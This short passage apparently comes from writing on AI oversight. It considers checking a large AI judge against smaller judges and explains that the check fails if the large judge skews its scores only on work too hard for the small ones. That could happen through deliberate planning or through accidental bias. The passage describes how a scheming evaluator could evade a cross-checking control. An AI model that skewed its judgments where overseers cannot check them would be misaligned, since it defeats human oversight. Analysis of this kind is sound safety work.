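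The comparison would fail if the large judge skewed its scores only on work too difficult for the small judges. A judge that planned could do this deliberately, and an ordinary bias could produce the same pattern by accident if it came from knowledge only the large judge had. The auditor would again have to explain the large network itself to check its scores on that work.
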